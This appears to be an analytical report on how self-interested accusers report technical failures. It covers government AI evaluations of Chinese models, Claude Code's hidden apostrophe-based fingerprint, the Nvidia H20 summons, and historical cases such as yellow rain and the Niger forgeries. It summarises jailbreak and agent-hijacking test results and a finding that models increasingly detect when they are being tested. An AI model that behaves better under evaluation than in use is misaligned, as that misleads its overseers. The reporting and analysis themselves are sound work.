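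The gap is smaller on other measures. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In the same data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored just above GPT-5 from August 2025 and below GPT-5.2 from December, so it was between four and eight months behind. An analyst could honestly quote either figure. All these sources put the Chinese or open models behind.

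It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Brand and Lambert read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap. So did The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, which contrasted it with a steadier gap on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. But CAISI wrote that the American lead tended to be roughly eight months, which suggests a stable gap. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in the newsletter *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute had found the gap in hacking ability shrinking in 2026. By October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily was claiming a gap of only about 3 per cent, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). This figure is in different units from CAISI's, and each suits the government that quotes it.

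One of Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert's objections is that CAISI's test conditions understate what models can do in practice. CAISI gave every model the same simple set of tools and the same budget. But developers train their models to work inside particular coding programs, and a model may lose more than its competitors when a tester takes its usual program away. Brand and Lambert disagree about what this implies. Brand thinks the best open models are close to the closed ones, while Lambert thinks the closed ones are further ahead.

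### Repeating the tests

Anyone with enough computing power can download V4 Pro and run most of CAISI's benchmarks on it. For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, and found that it performed strongly on short hacking tasks. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-2, lists scores on that test of 60.4 per cent for Kimi K3 and 92.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released a week before Kimi K3, in its *Results* (2026). These scores agree with CAISI's finding about who leads on the test, but they don't replicate its V4 Pro result, because ARC Prize lists only later versions of the DeepSeek model.

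Outsiders can repeat the ability tests much more easily than the safety tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on another Chinese open model, all but one of the ability benchmarks in current use were public, but the benchmarks for agent hijacking and for malicious requests about hacking and biology were all private. There are good reasons to keep them private, because a published list of dangerous biology questions could help people who want to cause harm, and developers could train their models to refuse exactly those questions. But this means third parties have to take on trust the claims that most resemble Southland's.

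An outsider can still run a similar test. CAISI reported that it had earlier used AgentDojo, an open-source hijacking test from ETH Zurich, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A university could run AgentDojo on DeepSeek's weights. The result would not reproduce the figure of 12, but it could show whether the gap is large.

In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI also took some care to avoid distorting the results itself. To measure hijacking, it picked the best of 31 public attacks for each model on one set of scenarios and then scored that attack on another, which kept lucky wordings from inflating the score. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, the model's developer, because GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

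In the safety tests, the American models ran with their companies' filters on, as customers get them, while GLM-5.2 ran from downloaded weights without any added filter. This is the right comparison for a company that wants to host GLM-5.2 itself. It doesn't show what users of Z.ai's own service would see, and CAISI warned that tests of that service might give different results.

### Results that did not suit the tester

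A report that sometimes favours the other side deserves more trust than one that never does. CAISI found that public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests even with a jailbreak, and that the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. The V4 Pro report found that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than the American reference model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the 2025 finding on cost. An office producing only propaganda would probably have left out the favourable results.

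In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models completed it in six and seven. The institutes noted that the network had no active defenders and that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rested on a single benchmark. They also ran the American models with their companies' filters off, so the comparison measured abilities that customers would not get.

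Because Britain took part, a second government has endorsed the result, but Britain is an American ally. A Chinese reader would trust the result more if Brazil or Singapore had endorsed it.

Chinese institutes also publish unflattering results about Chinese models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in July 2025. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, according to ChinAI (2026), a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful answers rose by 200 per cent under attack. It mostly left out the models' names, which lets companies fix such flaws quietly and gives foreign governments little to quote.

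CAICT tested only Chinese models, so its ratings cannot show whether it would judge an American model more harshly. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, applied one set of tests to Chinese and American models in 2025 and concluded that none of them had crossed its most serious risk thresholds, a finding that neither government can use against the other.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a research lab's finding that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never detecting that they were being tested to doing so nearly as often as American models. Both countries' models may therefore behave better in tests than in use.

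### The hidden marker in Claude Code

Claude Code is an Anthropic program that lets Claude models write and run software on a user's computer. Anthropic does not offer its products in China, but many Chinese developers use them through intermediaries. In late June 2026, independent developers found that Claude Code had been secretly marking some of these users.

The Reddit user LegitMichel777 first exposed the feature, according to *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (The Decoder, 2026). A developer called Thereallo took the program apart to check its privacy and published a technical description in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026). Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, in this case the line giving today's date that Claude Code adds to its instructions to the model.

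Schmalbach (2026) independently reproduced the fingerprinting mechanism in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*. It worked only if the user had set Claude Code to send requests to an address other than Anthropic's. The program then compared that address with a concealed list of 147 internet domains, many of them Chinese, and with 11 keywords such as "deepseek" and "moonshot". It recorded the result by using one of four nearly identical apostrophes in the word "Today's". If the computer's clock was set to Chinese time, it also wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens.

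Four apostrophes and two date formats make eight combinations, enough to record the answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether the address is on the list, whether it contains one of the keywords, and whether the computer is set to Chinese time. Schmalbach found the marker in version 2.1.91 but not in 2.1.90, so other developers could check the finding by comparing the two.

Anthropic soon confirmed it. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote on X that it was "an experiment we launched in March". He said the company had wanted to stop unauthorised resellers and protect itself against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. He added that Anthropic had since built better protections and would remove the code in the next day's release. The code had been in the program since early April, so an American government decision of 12 June cannot have prompted the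 marker, although the security company Malwarebytes suggested this as a possible cause in *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026).

On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database publicly warned of a security backdoor in Anthropic's AI coding tool. The industry ministry runs this database, which is separate from the one that Recorded Future linked to the Ministry of State Security. According to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), the database said it had "detected" the backdoor, which it described as a severe threat that could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic without their consent. The specialist press had already been reporting the allegations for a week. Reuters reported that the warning covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 of the tool and advised people to uninstall them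 or upgrade.

Much of this was true. The code existed in those versions, Anthropic had hidden it on purpose, and it recorded some information about users' locations and company connections. Users had not agreed to it, and the release notes had not mentioned it. The database's advice, that a newer version would solve the problem, was also moderate.

How much information reached Anthropic is less certain. Schmalbach had captured no live traffic, and pointed out that an intermediary could read the marker or fail to pass it on. But Anthropic had presumably built the marker to read it, so at least some of the markers must have arrived. The warning mentioned "location", but the marker could not reveal which city a computer was in, only that it was on Chinese time.

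The word "backdoor" went furthest beyond the evidence. Anthropic had hidden the marker on purpose, but the word also implies secret access. Penligent, a security vendor, concluded that the evidence showed a failure of transparency, but not that Anthropic or anyone else had secret control of developers' machines. Schmalbach, who was critical of Anthropic, would not call the code proven spyware and preferred "covert route fingerprinting". The warning frightened people partly because of what a program with Claude Code's wide access to users' files could do, regardless of what this code did.

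Anthropic replied that its policy had never allowed people in China to use the product (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). That policy may explain why the company wanted to identify users there, but not why it hid the method. Schmalbach thought the company could simply have blocked unauthorised routes or told users it was checking for them.

Some of those spreading the alarm stood to gain from it. Alibaba, which sells a competing tool called Qoder, barred its staff from using Claude Code starting 10 July. Anthropic had earlier accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and others of training their models on Claude's answers. *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026) named Qoder and ByteDance's Trae as likely winners and quoted a Beijing lawyer who expected more Chinese companies to give up foreign AI tools. These are forecasts, and no sales figures or leaked plan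 show that officials issued the warning to help Chinese companies. Officials would have had reason to warn the public about this code even if no Chinese company sold a rival product.

An editorial in China's state-run Global Times, *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026), compared Anthropic to a repairman who secretly goes through the owner's documents and passes the information to accomplices. Nothing in the developers' findings suggests that the marker read anybody's documents. The editorial accused Western politicians of calling Chinese AI a Trojan horse without evidence. It also recommended Chinese open models, citing unnamed observers who thought GLM-5.2 comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at a fifth of the cost. In CAISI's tests, the two models did equally well on graduate-level science questions, but Opus 4.8 did much better on software, scoring 60.7 per cent on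 PortBench against GLM-5.2's 41.7.

This case was much easier to verify because it involved a program on users' computers rather than an AI model. Developers could open the program and read what it did. If Anthropic had put the same check on its own servers, nobody outside the company could have found it this way.

### The summons over Nvidia's H20 chip

The American company Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market, with reduced performance to satisfy American export rules. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. On 31 July, two weeks after Nvidia announced sales would resume, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned the company to explain "backdoor" security risks in the chip and submit documents about them.

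The regulator published no technical evidence. It said that American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The first claim was accurate. A bill then before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would have required a way to verify where exported chips were. But the proposal is poor evidence that Nvidia's chips already reported their location, since lawmakers would then have had less reason to demand it.

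Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer statement opposing backdoors and "kill switches" in principle, because hackers would find them too. Neither statement proves anything about the H20, since a company with a secret backdoor would deny it in the same words, and outsiders cannot read a chip with billions of transistors as they could read Claude Code. Nvidia also had a stake in the matter, as it was arguing against the tracking bill in Washington.

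Nvidia has since developed software that can help verify where its chips are. Such tracking is therefore technically possible, as the Chinese regulator had implied, but software that customers choose to install is very different from a secret feature in a chip already on sale.

The timing is grounds for suspicion. American and Chinese negotiators met in Stockholm on 28 and 29 July to discuss extending a tariff truce due to expire on 12 August, and they extended it on 11 August. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy more Chinese chips. In mid-July, Lutnick said on television that the United States was not selling China its best chips and wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. After hearing this, Beijing might have sincerely wanted to depend less on Nvidia, and might also have found a security scare useful. During August, Chinese officials discouraged companies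 from buying the H20, and Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to stop work on it.

The summons could have served as pressure in the talks, as help for Chinese chipmakers or as an honest inquiry, and the public record is consistent with all three. Asking a supplier for documents is not quite an accusation, but many buyers would take it as one, even though the regulator did not have to prove anything.

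### The five claims in each case

Northland's motives would be hard to establish, but in the Claude Code case Anthropic made the cause clear almost immediately by admitting what it had done.

| Claim | DeepSeek's weak safeguards | Claude Code's hidden marker | The H20 "backdoor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure exists | Yes, and a fierce critic agrees | Yes, and Anthropic confirmed it | No published evidence |
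| How often it occurs | 94 per cent of malicious requests against 8, with a common jailbreak | Only for users with a custom address; no published count | Unknown |
| How much harm it does | Shown in simulations; Lutnick's "dangerous" goes further | Answers to three yes-or-no questions; "severe threat" goes further | Tracking or remote shutdown, both hypothetical |
| What caused it | Hartford blames a small safety budget | A deliberate choice by Anthropic, for reasons that critics find inadequate | Inferred from American proposals |
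| Whether it breaches an agreement | No agreement to breach | No agreement between the states; a complaint about users' consent | No agreement between the states; the regulator cited Chinese security and data laws |

Both governments kept closer to the evidence when describing what a system did than when describing the danger it posed. In the two software cases they barely needed to invent anything, because the true findings were already embarrassing. The H20 summons shows that a government can also raise an alarm with no published finding, if the product is hard to inspect and buyers are already nervous.

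## What happened when motivated accusers reported failures in other fields?

People outside Beijing may not learn for years why Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia. Some older accusations in other fields are easier to judge because governments have since released documents or experts have had time to repeat the tests. Three of the five cases below began with the US government accusing another state. In the other two, the accusers or their partners could make money if a company's share price fell.

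### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused Soviet-backed forces from Laos and Vietnam of using toxin weapons against Khmer Rouge soldiers in Cambodia and Hmong villages in Laos. The Hmong are a highland people, and many had fought in an army recruited by the CIA. Haig and his successor listed some 400 alleged attacks between 1975 and 1982. Refugees described a yellow substance that fell like rain, and handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported finding trichothecenes, poisons that moulds make, in some samples. If Haig was right, Moscow had broken the 1972 treaty banning toxin weapons.

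The charge suited the Reagan administration, which was asking Congress to pay for new chemical weapons and believed that the Soviet Union cheated on arms treaties. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) noted that the administration put the charge in the president's first report to Congress on Soviet treaty violations, in 1984, and was still repeating it in 1987.

*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) is the fullest account of what went wrong. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, was a leading critic of the charge and did some of the research against it, so the account is not neutral. But much of it rests on the US government's own telegrams.

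American officials had held samples of the yellow spots since 1979. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, put one under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries later examined at least 100 samples, all of them mostly pollen. At a press briefing in November 1982, two American intelligence analysts suggested that the pollen was part of the weapon, because it would rise as dust after the poison dried and lodge in people's lungs. One called it a "very clever, clever mixture". Meselson and Robinson point out that the spots did not turn to dust.

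Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, then found the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, and that no two spots had the same mixture of pollen, even on one leaf. A poison made in a Soviet factory should have been more uniform. In April 1983 Thomas Seeley, a Yale bee expert, heard a description of the spots and said they were bee droppings.

Nobody knew whether Asian honeybees could produce enough droppings at once to look like rain. Seeley, Meselson and Pongthep Akratanakul, a Thai bee expert, went to Thailand in March 1984 to find out. They saw a swarm, flying almost too high to notice, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre in a few minutes. A newspaper report from that year, *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*, describes a shower that hit Meselson. Chinese scientists had attributed a similar scare in Jiangsu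 province to bee droppings in a 1977 article, but Western investigators only learned of it in 1983.

A chemist at Rutgers University also reported trichothecenes, in a sample that ABC News had obtained and that Nowicke later found to be mostly pollen. But government laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Sweden could not confirm that the toxins were present. The US Army's chemical laboratory found none in 251 environmental samples from the alleged attacks, and Porton Down found none in about 70 samples of various kinds. Neither laboratory found any in its portion of the sample in which the Minnesota laboratory had measured the most toxin. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with larger amounts of the same toxins for years, and traces may have contaminated its samples. Military intelligence analysts argued that the toxin had broken down before the other laboratories tested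 for it, but Meselson and Robinson found no experiment showing that it would break down in storage.

In 1987 a member of the American military medical intelligence centre reviewed the Minnesota laboratory's results for 146 people in a comparison group. Twenty-four of them, about one in six, had tested positive, compared with nearly 40 per cent of samples from alleged victims. That gap could be used to defend the charge, but the laboratory might have contaminated some samples more than others. In experiments on monkeys, the main trace of the poison was useful evidence only within six hours of exposure, and refugees had given their samples weeks later. The reviewer concluded that the blood and urine results were not evidence of toxin use.

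The early interviews had also been poor. In 1979 an American army team spoke only to refugees whom its interpreters had picked as eyewitnesses, and it used a questionnaire that presupposed an attack. A joint State and Defense Department team began checking the stories in November 1983. One man had said he saw attacks on a village, but when the team asked how he could have seen them from the distant jungle where he was fighting, he said that others had told him. The team investigated 36 suspected attacks over about seven months and found no medical confirmation of any. In November 1985 it told Washington that its information was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. The government did not publish this, and outsiders learned of it through freedom-of-information requests.

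The charge still has defenders, and Tucker (2001) noted that the United States had not retracted it. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reviewed a large body of declassified evidence in *Can an Attribution Assessment Be Made for Yellow Rain?* (2007). They concluded that the evidence strongly supported the use of chemical or biological weapons but did not allow a definitive judgement. Analysts at the medical intelligence centre argued that the attacks had mostly stopped by the time the careful interviews began. Many Hmong say that bees can't explain how their relatives died.

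That last point is fair, since bee droppings explain the spots but not the deaths. Meselson and Robinson attribute the deaths and illnesses to disease and ordinary weapons. They stress that nobody recovered a chemical shell or rocket, although more than half of the interviews in Haig's report mentioned rockets. It is hard to rule out that someone used another chemical at some point, but the evidence the US government published doesn't show it. The general suspicion of Moscow was reasonable, because the Soviet Union was secretly running a huge biological weapons programme in breach of the same treaty.

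### The size of Soviet nuclear tests

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield (explosive force) above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side had to estimate the other's yields from the shock waves that reached its seismic stations abroad. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how the Americans did this. They measured the size of the wave, called its magnitude, and converted it to a yield with a formula based on explosions of known size:

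M = A + B log q + c

Here M is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, A and B are constants, and c is a correction for the ground under the test site. The Americans had worked out A and B mainly from their tests in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the wave, but the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cooler and lets more of it through, so the same bomb looks bigger in Kazakhstan. The Americans already knew about this problem, because when they set off an 80-kiloton bomb under an Alaskan island in 1965, the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

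In 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force agreed that yield estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to be sure of not missing a violation. If the ground in Kazakhstan doubled the apparent yield (an invented figure), half the correction would leave the estimate too high by a factor of the square root of two, because magnitudes are logarithms. A legal 150-kiloton test would then appear to be about 212 kilotons.

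From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the accusations helped officials who opposed a complete ban on testing, because it was hard to justify a stricter treaty when nobody could verify the existing one. Christopher Paine was not a neutral observer, since he worked for an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some people in the government hoped to hold off a ban by spending time on a monitoring method that would be useless for enforcing one.

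Officials also misused the margin of error. They described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. In 1987 a Pentagon official told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test would have had less than one chance in 40 of appearing legal, and an equal chance of looking bigger than 600, so the Soviet Union couldn't have relied on such a test going undetected. In 1988 the head of the US arms control agency said he thought violations likely because the United States could not verify beyond reasonable doubt that there were none, but the same reasoning would apply to any country whose compliance could not be fully checked.

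The uncertainty was also smaller than officials said. Combining Z independent methods, each with an uncertainty factor of K, reduces the factor to K^(1/√Z). For example, three methods that are each accurate to a factor of two are together accurate to a factor of about 1.5.

Seismologists outside the government disputed the charge throughout the 1980s. Some calculated the yields from surface waves and found that the seven largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan up to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating" on a failure to allow for geology. Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment whether the Soviet Union had complied, and the office answered in 1988 in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*. According to Van der Vink and Paine, that study found that a few Soviet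 tests still came out above the limit even with the best correction, but by no more than measurement error would produce. The treaty also allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

The two governments then measured each other's explosions on site, in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The Americans used CORRTEX, a system in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX measured an American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. According to the Soviet news agency TASS, distant Soviet seismic stations had measured it at 140 kilotons. American officials had been less forgiving when a Soviet test appeared to be over the limit, but they said this test was clearly legal. They were probably right, because CORRTEX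 could be wrong by about 30 per cent.

Moscow also gave Washington the yields of five earlier tests. Together with the joint experiment, these gave the Americans the Soviet explosions of known size they had lacked for checking their formula. Washington would not release the data, although Van der Vink and Paine say Moscow had agreed to it. In 1989, however, a Soviet journal published the yields of many tests. A seismic station in Norway had readings for four of them, which agreed with the published yields to within 30 per cent.

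In February 1990 the US government stopped alleging "likely" violations and wrote only that past evidence had suggested some tests were over the limit. The treaty was ratified that December, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits this to the success of the joint experiments. The Air Force's own panel had accepted 13 years earlier that the estimates needed correcting.

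The Americans applied a formula that worked in Nevada to a place where it didn't, but nobody faked anything. AI testers make a similar mistake when they use one automatic scorer on two models without checking that it makes the same errors on both.

### The Niger documents

In January 2003, while making the case for invading Iraq, President George W. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought large amounts of uranium from Africa. One of his main arguments for war was that Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme. Letters about selling uranium to Iraq, apparently from the government of Niger, were behind the uranium claim.

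The letters were forgeries. A source close to the United Nations investigation thought the forger was probably someone in Niger's embassy in Rome who wanted quick money, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Fake document tied to Niger Embassy*. IRmep, a campaign group and so a weaker source, says a middleman asked an Italian magazine for 15,000 euros for the papers. Neither account suggests that the US government forged the letters, but it had its own motive to believe them.

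The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* sets out the dates. On 9 October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of papers about an alleged uranium deal between Iraq and Niger. State Department analysts soon told other agencies that they seriously doubted the papers. The CIA did not examine its copies until much later, and a Senate committee criticised it for the delay, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. On 19 December, the State Department publicly accused Iraq of hiding its attempts to buy uranium from Niger. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, immediately asked for the evidence. It received the papers 47 days later, on 4 February 2003.

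Jacques Baute, who led the agency's Iraq team, was travelling for much of that month. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, he recalled that once he could spend a couple of hours with the papers, it was obvious that they were wrong. The agency compared their form, contents and signatures with those of real letters from Niger's government, according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. One letter dated October 2000 carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989, as Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium* reported. A senior agency official told the magazine that anyone using Google could have spotted some of the other mistakes.

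The agency told the Americans on 3 March that the papers were forgeries, and its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March. According to a former Reuters reporter's account in BusinessLIVE (2023), ElBaradei's team hoped the truth would give them more time. The United States invaded Iraq twelve days after he spoke.

Baute's explanation for why nobody in Washington stopped such an easily spotted forgery was that analysts shaped their work to please the people above them, who expected proof that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The uranium claim also seemed to have independent support. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that Paris had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger and thought it was true. The day after the agency reported the forgery, Washington learned that the French had relied on the same papers. The CIA's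 earlier reports, which came from a foreign intelligence service, were also based on the forgeries.

The CIA did not dispute the agency's conclusion. Its note of 11 March, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), added that the CIA had expressed concern about the papers when handing them over. Some British officials continued to say they had other, reliable intelligence about Iraq and Niger, which Britain has not published. An Iraqi official had visited Niger in 1999, but a former prime minister of Niger who met the Iraqis that year said they did not discuss uranium. The American team that searched Iraq after the invasion found no sign that Iraq had tried to buy uranium abroad.

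A forged conversation with Northland's AI model might be just as easy to expose. A model may have a recognisable style, and it cannot mention an event from after its training unless told about it. But the laboratory would need the full conversation to spot the forgery, and Southland might take as long to hand it over as Washington did.

### Pacemakers and a bet on the share price

On 25 August 2016 the American investment firm Muddy Waters published a report on implanted pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. The firm had seen demonstrations of two attacks, one that made a device malfunction and another that drained its battery. According to the text on Hedge Fund Alpha, Muddy Waters saw a strong possibility that St. Jude would lose close to half its revenue for about two years while it repaired the devices.

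Muddy Waters had sold St. Jude's shares short, so it would profit if their price fell. The security firm MedSec had found the flaws. Muddy Waters paid MedSec a fee for the research and promised it a percentage of any profits, according to a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News (2016). Neither firm warned St. Jude before the report came out. On the day it did, the shares fell 5 per cent according to Reuters and 10 per cent according to MD+DI's *St. Jude Medical Strikes Back*, probably because one used the closing price and the other the day's low. The next day, St. Jude issued a statement, reprinted by MPO (2016), that called the report "false and misleading". The company later sued both firms.

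Five days after the report, researchers at the University of Michigan challenged part of its evidence. Muddy Waters had published a picture of error messages as proof that an attack had crashed a defibrillator. The university's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016) explains that the team got the same messages from a new defibrillator of the same model without connecting the wires that would run to a patient's heart. Kevin Fu, who led the work, compared the claim to thinking that hackers had taken over your computer when you had forgotten to plug in the keyboard. In a later test, described in Secure Medicine's *Correlation is Not Causation*, the researchers found that a device could pace normally while the screen looked alarming.

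The Michigan team said that the evidence was inconclusive, not that the report was false. The team had no financial ties to either side. Bishop Fox, a security firm, later repeated the attacks and said that the accusers' claims were accurate, but lawyers for Muddy Waters and MedSec had hired it.

The US government published its findings in January 2017, about four and a half months after the accusation. CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017), a federal security advisory, credits MedSec with finding a flaw in the box that sends data from a patient's implant to the doctor. The box and the company's website did not verify each other's identity, so an attacker could get between them. St. Jude had confirmed the flaw and written a fix. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.9 out of 10 but notes that only a highly skilled attacker could exploit it. According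 to the American Hospital Association (2017), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that an attacker could change an implant's settings and quickly drain its battery, but that it knew of no patient who had been harmed.

In April 2017 the FDA sent a *Warning Letter* to Abbott, which had bought St. Jude. Walker's *FDA Warns on Abbott's St. Jude Pacemakers and Defibrillators* reported that St. Jude had paid for an outside security analysis in 2014 and then left the findings out of its own risk ratings. According to Mondaq, they included a universal unlock code built into the product. St. Jude had been warned about its devices' security two years before it dismissed the accusers' report.

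In August 2017 the company issued a software update for all its radio-controlled pacemakers, and the FDA treated the update as a recall. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, calls it the first FDA recall over cybersecurity. But the recall did not shut down the business for two years. *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* (CenterWatch, 2017) reports that new pacemakers would come with the update installed, so the company was still making them.

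The devices had serious security flaws, as the accusers said, but the accusers were wrong about the screenshot and the lost revenue. The Michigan team was right about the screenshot, but some people mistakenly took its work as proof that the devices were safe.

### Thirteen flaws in AMD's processors

In March 2018 CTS Labs, a little-known Israeli security firm, announced that it had found 13 flaws in processors and related chips from the American chipmaker AMD. It gave AMD less than a day's notice before publishing, though researchers often give a manufacturer about 90 days to fix a problem. The firm said in a disclaimer that it might have a financial interest in the companies it reported on. On the same day a short seller called Viceroy Research published an "obituary" for AMD, arguing that its shares were worth nothing. Viceroy said it got the CTS Labs report from an anonymous source. There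 is no public proof that CTS Labs itself bet against AMD.

Many experts dismissed this because it looked like an attempt to move the share price. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, said it looked more like stock manipulation than a security warning. But before publication, CTS Labs had paid Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits to check its work, and he confirmed that the flaws were real and that the attack code worked. Guido was paid, but AMD came to the same conclusion about a week later and promised fixes within weeks.

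The dispute then moved to how much the flaws mattered. An attacker needed administrator rights on a computer to use them and, as AMD stressed, someone with those rights can already read its files and install software. The counter-argument was that the flaws could let an attacker hide in the chip's security processor, where antivirus programs can't scan, and stay there even after the owner reinstalled the operating system. That would matter much more to a government or a bank than to someone with a laptop at home. Trail of Bits thought that most users faced no immediate risk, because few attackers could put in the work needed to exploit the flaws.

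AMD's share price hardly moved that day. Investors may have doubted CTS Labs or thought the flaws were minor, but either way the prediction that AMD would collapse was wrong.

### Accusers who hide their names

Unlike Muddy Waters and CTS Labs, the accusers that Columbia University law professor Joshua Mitts studied in *Short and Distort* (2020) used pseudonyms. He examined 1,720 attacks on medium-sized and large American companies, published online between 2010 and 2017. Share prices tended to fall after an attack and then rebound sharply. Mitts estimated the total mispricing at more than $20.1 billion, or about $12 million per attack.

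A true accusation should lower a company's value permanently, so if the price recovers within days, investors have probably decided that the accusation was false or exaggerated. Mitts also found unusual trading in stock options around the attacks, which suggests that some of the attackers were betting on the fall they were about to cause.

An author who does this repeatedly ought to lose readers' trust. Mitts compared writing styles to check whether different pseudonyms belonged to the same person. He concluded that authors built trust under one name, used it until the market stopped believing them, and then started again under a new one.

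A price rebound doesn't prove that a claim was false. Investors may panic over a true report and then calm down, or a company may win them back with a misleading denial. Mitts also did not randomly assign authors to use real names or pseudonyms, so people who choose pseudonyms may be less honest to begin with. Others may have good reasons to hide their names, such as fear of losing their jobs or being sued.

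A government can't change its name after being caught lying, but it can protect its reputation by publishing false claims through someone who can. If Southland posted its claim about Northland's model through an unknown security blog, readers would have no track record to judge the author by, and Southland would lose no credibility when the claim was disproved.

### What the cases have in common

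| Accusation | What the accuser could gain | What proved true | Who checked, and how | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow rain (1981) | Support for its view that Moscow cheats, and for new chemical weapons | The yellow spots existed; government laboratories in four countries could not confirm the toxin | Pollen and bee experts, who watched a shower; government laboratories, which retested samples | Two and a half years to see a bee shower; no retraction |
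| Soviet nuclear tests (1981) | An argument against a full test ban | The signals were strong, but within the expected error for legal tests | Seismologists, who corrected for geology; both governments, at a joint experiment | Seven years to the experiment, nine until Washington softened the charge |
| Uranium from Niger (2002) | A reason to invade Iraq | An Iraqi visit to Niger; the papers were forged | The IAEA, which compared them with real letters | 47 days to get the papers, a few hours to spot the forgery |
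| St. Jude heart devices (2016) | Profit from a falling share price | Serious flaws; not the screenshot or the predicted loss of revenue | Michigan researchers, who repeated a test; the company and the FDA | Five days to the first challenge, four and a half months to official confirmation |
| AMD processors (2018) | Possible profit from a falling share price | All 13 flaws; their severity is disputed | A paid outside expert, who ran the attack code; then AMD | Checked before publication; AMD agreed in about a week |

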